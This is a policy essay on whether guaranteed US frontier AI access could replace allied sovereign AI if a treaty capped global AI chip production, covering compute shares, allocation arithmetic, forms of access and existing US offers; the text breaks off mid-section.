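# Guaranteed access to US frontier AI and compute as a substitute for allied sovereign AI

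## What would a cap on AI chip output cost US allies, and what would they be offered?

Under a proposed arrangement, the United States would guarantee its allies access to its most capable AI models and the computing power to run them. Allies that could rely on this access would have less reason to build sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state controls itself. Writers disagree about whether sovereign AI must include models, chips and data centres or only control over the terms on which a country uses them. Choosing between guaranteed access and sovereign AI would become much harder if governments agreed to limit global production of AI chips.

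An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that AI models need. A country's compute is the computing power it has for AI, which depends on the number and quality of its chips and on the electricity to run them. Developers use compute to train models and to run them. To train a model, thousands of chips process vast amounts of data, often for months, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can sell access to the model over the internet and can also cut off that access. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

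Small and middle-sized countries struggle with the cost of training AI models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because inference costs rise with the number of users in a country, while training costs do not. A frontier model for 11 million Belgians would need the same training run as one for 340 million Americans.

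### The cap and the reasons for it

An output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips the world's factories may produce in a given period. People who want to slow AI down focus on chips because frontier training takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and very few companies can make them. The most detailed text is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argue that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

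The draft treaty relies mainly on a ban on large training runs. A cap on chip production is an optional supporting measure, since under Article VI the treaty's governing council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The cap is meant to slow breakout, in which a country with a large stock of spare chips leaves the treaty and trains a dangerous model before anyone can react. The drafters want a limit loose enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest expansion. They also consider banning production completely if inspectors cannot keep track of new chips, and they accept that this would lose the value those chips would have had in harmless uses.

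Article VI does not settle what the council would count, and the choice matters. The *AI chips* dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, shows that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. A cap on total computing power would have captured all of that growth, including the part that a cap on the number of chips would have missed.

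No output cap is in force, and production is still growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Governments have focused on who gets chips and where the chips come from. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), US officials drafted a rule in March 2026 that would require US permission for virtually every export of AI accelerators, though the draft might change or be abandoned. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that under one tier a foreign government might have to invest in US data centres or give security assurances to obtain 200,000 chips or more. Such a rule would restrict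 purchases without limiting production, but the draft shows that Washington was considering some control over allied purchases even without a cap.

### Where the world's compute is

A cap would limit only new chips and leave existing ones where they are, so how much a country would lose depends heavily on the chips it already has.

Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of global AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. The first two figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and have since become standard. These shares cover only the large clusters that researchers could find, perhaps a tenth of the total. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing a chip's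 peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The Oxford memo's own chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 of these units in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, or about 1.4 million in all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million by the end of that year.

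A newer estimate with a broader base supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and production data to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries, including the Gulf states and India as well as the treaty allies. Europe has roughly 5%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that writes scenarios about Europe's future in AI.

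*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

A data centre on allied soil does not necessarily belong to the ally. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A separate Epoch AI dataset lists Microsoft as the user of a campus at Sines, Portugal, that had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026.

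A cap would take away the growth in computing capacity that allies can expect even if their share of the world's AI chips stays small. Europe 2031 expects Europe's share to peak at 8% in 2028 and fall to slightly above 5% by 2031 without any cap. Because the total is growing fast, European AI data centres in the same forecast still grow from about 2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. Latecomers depend on such growth the most. South Korea, which has very little capacity today, has announced projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt.

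### Why chip-making countries lack frontier models

It seems odd that South Korea would be short of AI chips, or that Taiwan would depend on anyone for AI. Almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by a single Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, which manufactures other companies' designs, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A US firm such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, largely with American software. TSMC makes it using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and ultra-pure materials and machinery from Japan. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea supply the memory. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes this division of labour and identifies more than 50 points along the chain where one region controls over 65% of the world market. The finished chip goes to the buyer, usually an American cloud company with a site in Texas or Tennessee.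 TSMC is paid for its work and Taiwan has the factory, but neither gets an AI model from the arrangement.

Keeping some of the chips at home would not be enough either. A frontier developer also needs a data centre with ample power, researchers, and customers or backers who can pay for the next, larger model. Some of these countries are slow to supply power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 40 months from project approval to running chips in South Korea, compared with 24 in the United States, and that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Poleg's chart, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

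The manufacturing countries do have leverage, because inspectors would have to enforce any output cap inside factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and at the firms that equip them. None of these countries could make a modern AI chip alone, but several could wreck a cap by ignoring it.

### How long an ally would wait

Some arithmetic shows how much turns on the rule for sharing out scarce chips. It is an illustration with round numbers and predicts nothing.

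Epoch AI estimates that the world stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies that about 13 million were added that year. Suppose a treaty froze annual output at that level, and that a frontier-scale cluster has one million H100-equivalents. The largest site Epoch AI had observed by late May 2026 held about 760,000, and Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July. One million is modest for a whole company, since OpenAI had access to an estimated 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

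The ally has 50 million people, a little fewer than South Korea, or 0.6% of humanity. Assume that it holds 0.5% of existing compute and can spend $10 billion a year. The waiting time is then

years = cluster size ÷ (annual output × the ally's share of it).

The bidding case assumes that all buyers pay the same price, so a country's share of the chips equals its share of the spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide data-centre spending in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, which gives this ally a 1% share. They also note that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, and the last column of the table assumes five.

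| Allocation rule | Ally's share | H100-equivalents per year | Years to reach one million | Largest stock it could ever hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bidder | 1% | 130,000 | 7.7 | 650,000 |
| In proportion to existing compute | 0.5% | 65,000 | 15.4 | 325,000 |
| By population | 0.6% | 78,000 | 12.8 | 390,000 |

The last column shows a more serious problem than the waiting times. After five years the ally retires as many chips as it receives, so its stock stops growing. It never owns a cluster as large as those American companies were completing in 2026 under any of the three rules, even if it puts every chip into that cluster and leaves none for its hospitals, banks and armed forces.

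To buy the full million in one year, the ally would need one thirteenth of the world's annual output and would have to spend about $77 billion. It would be bidding against American technology companies that plan to spend about $670 billion in 2026. For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments to shared AI computing sites at a little over €20 billion in total.

The population rule would help little, since an ally of this size would still wait almost thirteen years for a frontier training cluster. A cluster needs many chips together, so sharing them out evenly gives many countries some compute but few of them enough for a frontier model. The rule would also cut the US share of new compute from 72% to about 4%, which no administration would sign.

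Without a cap, the same ally with the same 0.5% share would pass one million in its third year if output kept growing 2.5 times annually from the 2025 level. It would still trail the leaders, since Epoch AI lists a Meta site planned to hold 3.7 million at the start of 2028, but its cluster could train a model close to the best of 2026.

The result is less bleak if allies buy chips together or if software improves. The EU as one buyer, with 5% of compute, would receive 650,000 H100-equivalents a year under the proportional rule and have its million in about eighteen months, so the problem mainly affects allies that act alone. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If cluster sizes shrink at the same rate, the ally receiving 65,000 chips a year could match today's frontier in just under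 two years. Countries with more chips would have used the same improvements to move further ahead, so this helps an ally that wants a good model but does little for one that wants the best. The benefit would also disappear under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which bans the research that produces such gains.

### What the November 2025 draft gives to states that sign

That treaty is the closest thing to a worked-out cap, and it asks ordinary members to give up a lot. A member state may not carry out or permit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

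In return, a member keeps its AI chips and may continue using them, under supervision, to run existing models. It can also buy more, since there is a presumption of approval for transfers of AI chips between members and a presumption of denial for transfers to outsiders. Scher and colleagues present this as a reason to join, and they suggest that members could increase the pressure by barring outsiders from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet.

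The rest of the offer is vaguer. The essay that precedes the treaty text mentions "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as possible inducements. An appendix sketches a hypothetical course of negotiations in which pooled resources would let countries benefit from AI without the expense of fully independent programmes. Neither passage creates an obligation. But under the treaty's article on technical reviews, members gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. This rule is meant only to keep inspections from being used to leak other countries' models.

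Several of the treaty's terms would particularly trouble an ally. Article VI has no formula for dividing the chips that a cap allows. Sales between members are presumed legal, so the market would presumably decide who gets them, which is the highest-bidder case in the table. Transfers of chip-making machines, however, need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. South Korea therefore could not import a Dutch lithography machine unless both Washington and Beijing agreed. The same council can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, export or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, which for Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands could mean dismantling a national industry.

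The training ban applies to everyone, but it also affects countries unevenly. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models above the threshold already existed in mid-2025, and their owners would be allowed to keep running them. A country that had not trained such a model before the ban could not do so while the treaty lasted.

### The exchange at full strength

US allies would be trading a cap like the one in Article VI of the draft agreement for guaranteed access, but this exchange is hypothetical. The agreement itself would halt frontier training everywhere, including the United States, and does not commit any party to supply another with a model.

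The deal would roughly require allies to accept a limit on world chip output, help enforce it in their own factories, and give up any claim to enough chips to train their own frontier models. In return, the United States would guarantee them access to its frontier models and enough compute to run them at scale, even during a shortage or a political quarrel. The deal resembles the nuclear umbrella, the American promise to defend allies that gives them less reason to build nuclear weapons.

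The case for guaranteed access is strongest when chips are scarcest. If ten allies each insisted on a million-chip cluster, they would use ten million H100-equivalents, more than three quarters of a year's output under the illustrative cap, to produce ten models that did much the same thing. Sharing one model would free most of those chips for inference, which is where citizens and companies get the benefit. Allies would have frontier AI immediately, instead of waiting eight or fifteen years and still falling short of the goal. Having fewer frontier developers would also make inspection easier, which was the reason for the cap. Washington would have a motive to pay for the arrangement because it cannot run a cap without the countries that make the chips.

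Abecassis and colleagues give the best reasons to refuse the offer. They warn that countries without frontier AI of their own risk weakness if they hold back from foreign systems, as others pull ahead in productivity, science and military power. Adopting foreign systems risks dependency, because the supplier can copy their data, withhold its best models, worsen the service or cut it off, and charge what it likes. They propose that middle powers train a frontier model together, and the arithmetic for the EU gives that idea some support even under a cap.

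A guarantee is meant to give an ally the benefits of adopting US AI without the dependency, and a cap would make a failed guarantee more harmful. An ally that loses access today can at least order chips and start building. Under a cap, it would have to join the queue shown in the table while its remaining chips aged. An ally would therefore want to know exactly what it was getting before it signed, because "access" can mean anything from a subscription that a company may cancel to a copy of the model weights running on guarded machines in Seoul.

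## What could an access guarantee contain?

Leicht (2026), in *Import Imperatives*, sorts the dangers of importing AI into three levels. At the mildest level, as with an ordinary software vendor, prices rise each year or the customer stops getting the full-strength version. At the second, the supplier could throttle the service, much as oil exporters hold back production, either to keep prices up or to free computing power for a large training run or for customers at home. At the worst, it cuts the importer off. Leicht thinks a cutoff is unlikely because it would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business, though some governments will not want to rely on that.

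Leicht separates the levels because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A country worried about prices needs software that can switch between companies' models, not a national model. Leicht recommends guarding against throttling by buying inference from many providers in different places and building some capacity at home. He suggests preparing for a cutoff with a few high-security data centres for national-security work and, as a fallback, a less capable developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral. He doubts that anyone can entirely remove the risk of a cutoff, because running a whole economy on domestic models in peacetime would bankrupt a country before the emergency arrived.

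An output cap would weaken some of this advice. Buying from several providers helps when one of them has a problem, but a chip shortage would affect all of them at once. Competition would also do less to hold prices down if no provider could add much capacity. An ally would therefore care less about a choice of suppliers and more about a written guarantee of a fixed quantity.

### Why an ally cannot store AI for an emergency

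Oil importers protect themselves by stockpiling oil, but Leicht points out that "you can't stockpile AI capability". A model produces each answer on a chip when someone asks for it, and nobody can buy next year's answers in advance without knowing next year's questions. A buyer therefore always depends on what the supplier will provide that day.

An ally can store chips and a copy of a model's weights, but both become outdated. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that new generations of chips arrive so quickly that a company has to keep buying them to stay competitive, which gives the seller continuing influence over it. Old chips still work, so a reserve of them is much better than nothing.

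Under a cap, a reserve of idle chips would be hard to justify because other users would want every one of them. A more sensible reserve would run postponable work in normal times, such as scientific simulations, and switch to serving the health service or the armed forces in an emergency. The ally would still need a good model to run on the chips.

### Six ways to deliver access

The loosest arrangement is access through an application programming interface (API), in which a customer's software sends requests to the provider's servers. According to Leicht, most imported AI now arrives through APIs, consumer subscriptions and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. He considers none of these dependable enough for a strategic input. AI companies still experiment with their prices and range of models, and a foreign customer can rarely enforce the conditions of access. The US government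 can also intervene by issuing an order to the company, as it did in June 2026 with a directive on two Anthropic models. API access is the easiest form for the United States to offer because no chips or weights leave the country.

An ally could instead reserve a fixed amount of computing power in American data centres, together with the right to run a particular model there. This need not take up much of the United States' computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the EU's planned "gigafactories" are meant to hold around 100,000 AI chips each. If ten allies each reserved 100,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be one million, about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and roughly the size of one frontier training cluster.

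The reservation would protect an ally from a provider that found a better-paying customer, provided the contract had serious penalties. It would offer less protection against the US government. Belfield notes that the Defense Production Act, the main law Washington might use to direct AI companies, makes firms complete government orders before any others. The government has also offered allies little access to its own supercomputers. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, complains that the executive order on federal AI supercomputers gives American companies detailed routes to access but offers security partners one vague sentence about collaboration.

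American companies can also run the data centre in the ally's territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see advantages for the host, which can tax the site, inspect it and require the operator to work with local partners. A company that has invested billions in a country is also easier to negotiate with than one serving it from another continent. But the operator still controls the chips and the cloud software. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a study for Australia's United States Studies Centre, Merchant (2026) warns that American ownership gives Washington "jurisdictional hooks" in facilities abroad. Australia's A$2 billion Top Secret government cloud, due to open in 2027, will run on Amazon's infrastructure, with no alternative in place at that classification level.

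How much control the host gains depends on who operates the site. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, describe three arrangements that American cloud companies sell:

- The American company owns and runs everything but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their own encryption keys, so that it cannot read their data.
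- A local firm operates the cloud with American technology. In France, S3NS does this with Google's technology and Bleu with Microsoft's, under a structure designed to keep foreign authorities away from the data.
- The customer's own cleared staff run a system that has no connection to the company's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. Engineers call such a system air-gapped.

The first arrangement protects an ally's data better than its access. An ally that holds the encryption keys can keep Microsoft from reading its files but cannot stop Microsoft from shutting down the servers. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably take similar promises as an admission that US orders can reach the companies making them. A local operator is a stronger defence because Washington would have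 no direct authority over the people running the data centre. But the host country must first get a data centre, and OpenAI has shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

An air-gapped site becomes much more valuable if it holds the weights of a frontier model. The ally then has a working system on the first day of a dispute, and nobody in the United States can switch it off remotely if the site is truly isolated. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about that isolation, because many European defence agencies depend so heavily on American cloud companies that they may remain exposed to a "kill switch".

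The main objection for the United States is that the model could be stolen, and every additional site with a copy adds to that risk. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. At level three, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The higher levels are meant to stop a hostile state. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached level three. The US government would probably accept a few guarded installations for the ally's government to use, while the ally's banks and manufacturers kept using the API.

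A quota of chips would let the ally decide what to run. The nearest precedent is the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion of January 2025, which put countries into three tiers. The closest allies could buy almost freely, adversaries could buy nothing, and companies in a large middle group could import limited quantities without a licence. Those companies could get more by meeting security standards and giving up Chinese technology. *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), records angry reactions from countries in the middle tier, including Poland and Israel. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

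Those quotas limited how much a country could buy but did not oblige anyone to sell to it. A guarantee would need to set a minimum number of chips that suppliers must deliver each year, even if American buyers would pay more for them.

An ally that owned its chips might not be free of US control either. Belfield describes a possible security feature in which a small extra processor on the chip needs a digital certificate, and the chip slows down or stops if the certificate isn't renewed regularly. He proposes it as a defence against smuggling, but whoever issued the certificates could also use it to slow or stop an ally's chips. A cautious buyer would insist on issuing its own certificates, or at least on a system in which Washington could not act alone. The buyer would also need models worth running on the chips, and Leicht judges that open-weight models are usually a generation behind the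 frontier.

The furthest-reaching promise is a right to train models. An ally that could train its own would no longer need American updates and could keep improving its system after a cutoff, at least until its chips wore out. But permission to train would not be enough on its own. Under the illustrative cap, an ally the size of South Korea could never assemble a frontier cluster by itself, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid large training runs anyway. Hosting an American company's training runs would not automatically give an ally control of the resulting model, but it could help indirectly. CNAS's *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (2026) presents training sites as a better source of bargaining power than inference sites.

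The verdicts in the table are judgements, and rough ones, because few governments have had to find out.

| Form of access | Who can stop it | How fast | Higher prices or weaker versions | Throttling | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The AI company, or Washington through an order to it | Hours | Not removed | Not removed | Not removed |
| Reserved capacity in US data centres | The operator, the AI company or Washington | Hours to days | Reduced if the contract fixes the price and the model | Reduced, except in a US emergency | Not removed |
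| US-run data centre on allied soil | The US operator or Washington; harder with a local operator | Days; longer with a local operator | Reduced if the host sets terms before construction | Reduced once the site is running | Slightly reduced; more so with a local operator |
| Weights on an ally's secure machines | Nobody remotely, if the isolation is real; the AI company can withhold updates | Months, as the copy falls behind | Removed for the current model only | Removed, up to the capacity of the machines | Removed for a time |
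| Quota of chips | Exporting governments, chip sellers, and anyone who controls an on-chip lock | At the next delivery; immediately with a lock | Reduced, since the ally can run other models | Removed for installed chips | Removed for hardware only |
| Right to train models | Whoever controls chip supplies, or a treaty body | Years; immediately under a treaty ban | Removed if the ally's model is good enough | Removed, up to the ally's own capacity | Removed until the chips wear out |

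No single option in the table suits a whole country. Leicht favours combining them in layers, with API access for ordinary business and a local copy for state functions that cannot stop, and the table supports this approach. The value of the local copy depends on how quickly frontier models improve.

### How quickly a copy of the weights ages

Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset". The model becomes less capable relative to newer models but keeps its original abilities, so if it could translate a contract in January, it can still do so in December.

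Two trends give a rough idea of the speed. Merchant reports that the computing power behind frontier training runs doubles about every six months, which makes it four times larger after a year. Software also keeps improving, and at CNAS's rate, a doubling of efficiency every eight months, each unit of computing power goes about 2.8 times further after a year. The two multiply:

effective growth after t years = 2^(2t) × 2^(1.5t) = 2^(3.5t).

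After six months, a new frontier model has had about 3.4 times as much effective training as the ally's copy. After a year it has had about 11 times as much, and after two years 128 times. Usefulness does not rise in proportion, and for routine office work the difference might hardly matter.

Having an older model matters most where an opponent uses a newer one. Leicht expects attackers to get close to the frontier through stolen models, open-weight systems and tricks that defeat safeguards. Merchant makes the same point about software security, where a weaker model may fail to find flaws that a stronger one can exploit. A year-old model could therefore leave a defence ministry in serious trouble while still meeting a tax office's needs.

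A useful guarantee would need a timetable for updating the ally's local copy. If the ally received every new model within a month of its American release, its copy would never be far behind. Washington could still refuse each delivery, but the ally would keep the models it already had and fall behind only gradually. That would give it perhaps a year to negotiate, buy elsewhere or build its own.

A cap might lengthen that period considerably. If it stopped the growth of training runs but not research, efficiency gains alone would move the frontier ahead 2.8-fold in a year instead of 11-fold. The slowdown might take time to appear, because companies could move existing chips from inference to training. If research stopped too, as under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a copy of the weights would hardly become outdated. Handing over the weights would then be close to a permanent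 guarantee, so Washington would presumably be more reluctant to do it.

### The same model, but how much of it?

Capability parity would give an ally access to the same models as American users, at the same time and strength, but it wouldn't specify how much the ally could use. Under a cap, that quantity would be harder to guarantee than the quality of the models.

The United States has 340 million people and about 72% of the world's AI compute. To have as much compute per head, an ally of 50 million people would need 72% × 50/340, or 10.6% of the world total. The ally in the earlier illustration had 0.5%. The 10.6% figure overstates the need, because a good deal of American compute trains models or serves customers abroad. But even if only a quarter of it served requests from Americans, the ally would need 2.6%, five times what it had. Based on the world's stock at the end of 2025, the gap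 between 0.5% and 2.6% is around 430,000 H100-equivalents.

While chip production grows, an American company can serve an ally by ordering more chips. Under a cap on production, it would have to take capacity away from someone else. Any proposal for guaranteed access therefore has to settle how much an ally gets and who gets less when there is not enough. Few existing proposals do, understandably, since most assume that the supply of chips will keep growing.

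### Contracts with governments and companies

Leicht wants governments to stop leaving AI imports to individual firms and to negotiate framework agreements with the major developers. Each agreement would supply AI directly to the government and set guarantees and conditions for the contracts that private companies sign. OpenAI and others already sell country-level packages, but Leicht finds most of them too limited to supply a whole economy.

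Merchant works out the terms in more detail for Australia. She wants unrestricted access to the most capable models, at parity with the United States, and reliable American-provided inference inside Australia for sensitive uses. She would accept most other inference running wherever it is cheapest, in American-owned data centres if necessary. Australia would negotiate these terms with three parties.

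- **The US government** would make frontier access an explicit priority in a technology agreement and exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. The agreement should not depend on other negotiations, because Washington was able to suspend a similar deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues.
- **The AI companies** would give the Australian government full-strength models, prompt new releases and versions that run on classified systems. They would also agree not to treat Australian businesses as second-class customers on capability, release dates or price. Merchant adds a price ceiling for commercial users.
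- **The data centre operators** would commit to capacity, continuity and prices for sensitive work. In return they would get favourable conditions for investment, including planning approval and connections to the electricity grid.

Current agreements fall well short of this. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety research, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that commit each company to deploy AI within government. Merchant notes that these memoranda only partly cover secure government systems and leave out the wider market.

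Some of Merchant's terms would still work quite well under a cap. A promise to release new models to Australians on the same day as to Americans would take few chips to keep. A cap would make the commitment on domestic capacity more valuable, provided the commitment specified an amount, but Merchant limits it to sensitive deployments. Other users in Australia would be promised equal treatment but would still have to wait for compute.

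A price ceiling is worth little without an obligation to deliver. If chips are scarce and other customers will pay more than the ceiling, a company has an incentive to sell to them instead. It can do so without breaking the agreement by reporting that it has no capacity left. Leicht warns of the same problem in the oil trade, where exporters can always cite some constraint outside the contract.

A cap would also reduce what Australia has to offer the operators. Land and electricity are valuable while companies have more chips than places to plug them in, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive complaining of this problem. If chip production were frozen, the shortage would in time move from electricity to chips, and a quick grid connection would win fewer concessions. Merchant already says today's good terms reflect a buyer's market that scarce inference may soon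 end. An ally that wanted Merchant's terms would do better to negotiate them before a cap took effect.

A shortage clause would fill most of the gap. The ally could ask for a fixed amount of inference each year and a rule that any reduction falls on American and allied customers in the same proportion. American companies would dislike this rule, and so would a president who had to explain it to voters, but without it the ally is relying on goodwill. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes that alignment with a great power may bring benefits but does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis.

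*An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper that Leicht helped to write, sets out a plan from the exporters' side. It proposes that Washington promote AI exports to treaty allies and important undecided countries by organising companies into consortia, using diplomacy to settle customers' worries about sovereignty, and helping to finance projects that private lenders avoid. The aim is to make America the default supplier before China has a credible alternative. Under a cap, the financing would mostly help buyers outbid one another for the same chips. The consortia might still be useful, because the paper recognises that companies left alone may favour lucrative customers over strategic ones, and scarcity would make this more likely.

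### More data centres, or a larger share of them

Phillips-Robins and colleagues begin with the construction of computing infrastructure. They propose a "compute coalition", a loose network of democracies that build, use and govern AI together without a formal organisation or agreement on every question of AI policy. Members would speed up their own permits and grid connections, fast-track approval for one another's investors, and share safety research and reporting standards. The United States would gain sites, power and capital that it lacks at home, while allies would get tax revenue and more influence over how companies use the technology.

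The coalition makes good sense while the chip market is growing. If chip output were capped, a data centre that opened a year earlier in South Korea would take chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas, without adding to the world's compute. The United States would also need foreign sites less. If output stayed at its 2025 level, the country could keep its present share by absorbing about as many new chips each year as it did in 2025, and its total stock would eventually level off.

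Under a cap, the plan's export system would become more important. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that it favour coalition members, and that it perhaps be negotiated with allies instead of imposed on them like the Diffusion Framework. Their stated aim is to shift relative progress, not to speed up the overall buildout, and shares can shift at any level of output. But favouring members over outsiders would not settle how Japan and Germany divide the chips between them. A loose network has nobody to make that decision, so a capped coalition would need the formal structure that Phillips-Robins and colleagues preferred to avoid.

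CNAS draws a sharper line between countries. It wants the United States and its closest allies to keep frontier training, while American companies supply partners around the world with what it calls subfrontier compute. Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact, would become trusted frontier partners and help to overcome US shortages of electricity and sites. For other countries, CNAS recommends access to valuable AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". That comes close to the exchange of access for restraint, but CNAS's aim is to protect American leadership and limit Chinese influence, and its plan doesn't include a cap on output.

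Supplying applications would remain practical under a cap. A tax authority that rents an American system uses chips only when it has work to do, and those chips can serve someone else at night. Supplying compute to the whole world would be much harder. In May 2025 the United States agreed to a plan that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each were no more powerful than an H100, they would take almost 4% of output under the illustrative cap, nearly eight times what the ally with 0.5% of existing compute would receive.

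The choice of partners would also need to change. CNAS's six priority countries are the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and Britain. That list suits a contest with China for customers and influence. But a cap would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, none of which is on the list.

### Pooling the chips in one project

Belfield makes two linked proposals that come closer to rationing. The Secure Chips Agreement would determine which countries could buy large numbers of advanced chips. A new international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and members of the agreement would refuse to export such chips to any country that did not meet them. A country that later complied could start buying again.

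He would build the system in stages. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then document each chip's chain of custody and conduct random audits, so that they could trace a missing chip to its last responsible holder. Security features on the chips would come third, and members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only after that. The agreement controls who may buy chips but does not cap chip production. The registry and audits would still supply much of the information that inspectors would need to check compliance with such a cap.

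The agreement alone offers an ally a licence to buy chips. Under a cap, a hundred compliant countries could all hold licences and most could still get very few. Belfield's second proposal goes further. In a public-private partnership, the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would train frontier models together. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries' contributions affected how much technology they received and when. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

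The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one very large cluster, probably in the United States, and train a model on it. If this pilot went well, members would do the same with each new generation of chips and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects. Users in member countries could reach the finished model through a central API, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access locally. Inspectors would watch for illicit copying and modifications that gave the model dangerous abilities.

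This design works better under a cap than the others. Members share one training cluster, which leaves more chips for inference, and the design includes a rule for distributing them. Chip makers would sell their newest products first, and perhaps exclusively, to the partnership. Once the partnership moved to the next generation, its older chips could go to the licensed organisations in member countries. If the partnership kept its chips for two years and they lasted five, an ally would receive chips with three years of use left. Inference often runs well on chips of that age.

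In return, the allies would give up control. Belfield expects the United States to be the main decision-maker and to get the first and greatest access, while other members would be consulted but have no formal vote. They could protect themselves by settling terms before joining, by complaining and by leaving. He also considers an allied project less feasible than a private or national one. American technology companies would resist giving up first claim on new chips.

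Freedom to leave is worth less under a cap, because an ally that left would lose its supply of chips and models and have to compete for the rest of a fixed output, unless it could take the chip-making countries with it. Belfield imagines a rival project that combines Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap European and Canadian electricity, but he calls it very much a second-best option and points out that the East Asian members rely on American defence. An ally would therefore have to secure its share of inference, its timetable for updated weights and its protection in a shortage before the partnership absorbed the alternatives.

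## What has the United States offered its allies so far?

By December 2026 the United States had offered its allies permission to buy chips, help buying American AI systems, joint research and participation in supply-chain talks. None of these offers includes a fixed amount of inference, a timetable for new model weights or protection in a shortage. The Biden administration designed its offers to keep advanced chips away from China, and the Trump administration designed its offers to sell more American AI abroad. Neither tied its offers to an output cap, and both expected chip production to keep growing.

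### Chip limits by country

In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration published its Framework for AI Diffusion, which sorted countries into tiers for importing AI chips. The top tier could import them without limit. It had eighteen members besides the United States, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make AI chips or the machines used to produce them. But the framework divided both the EU and NATO. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, while Poland, Portugal and Greece were in the middle tier with India, Israel and Singapore.

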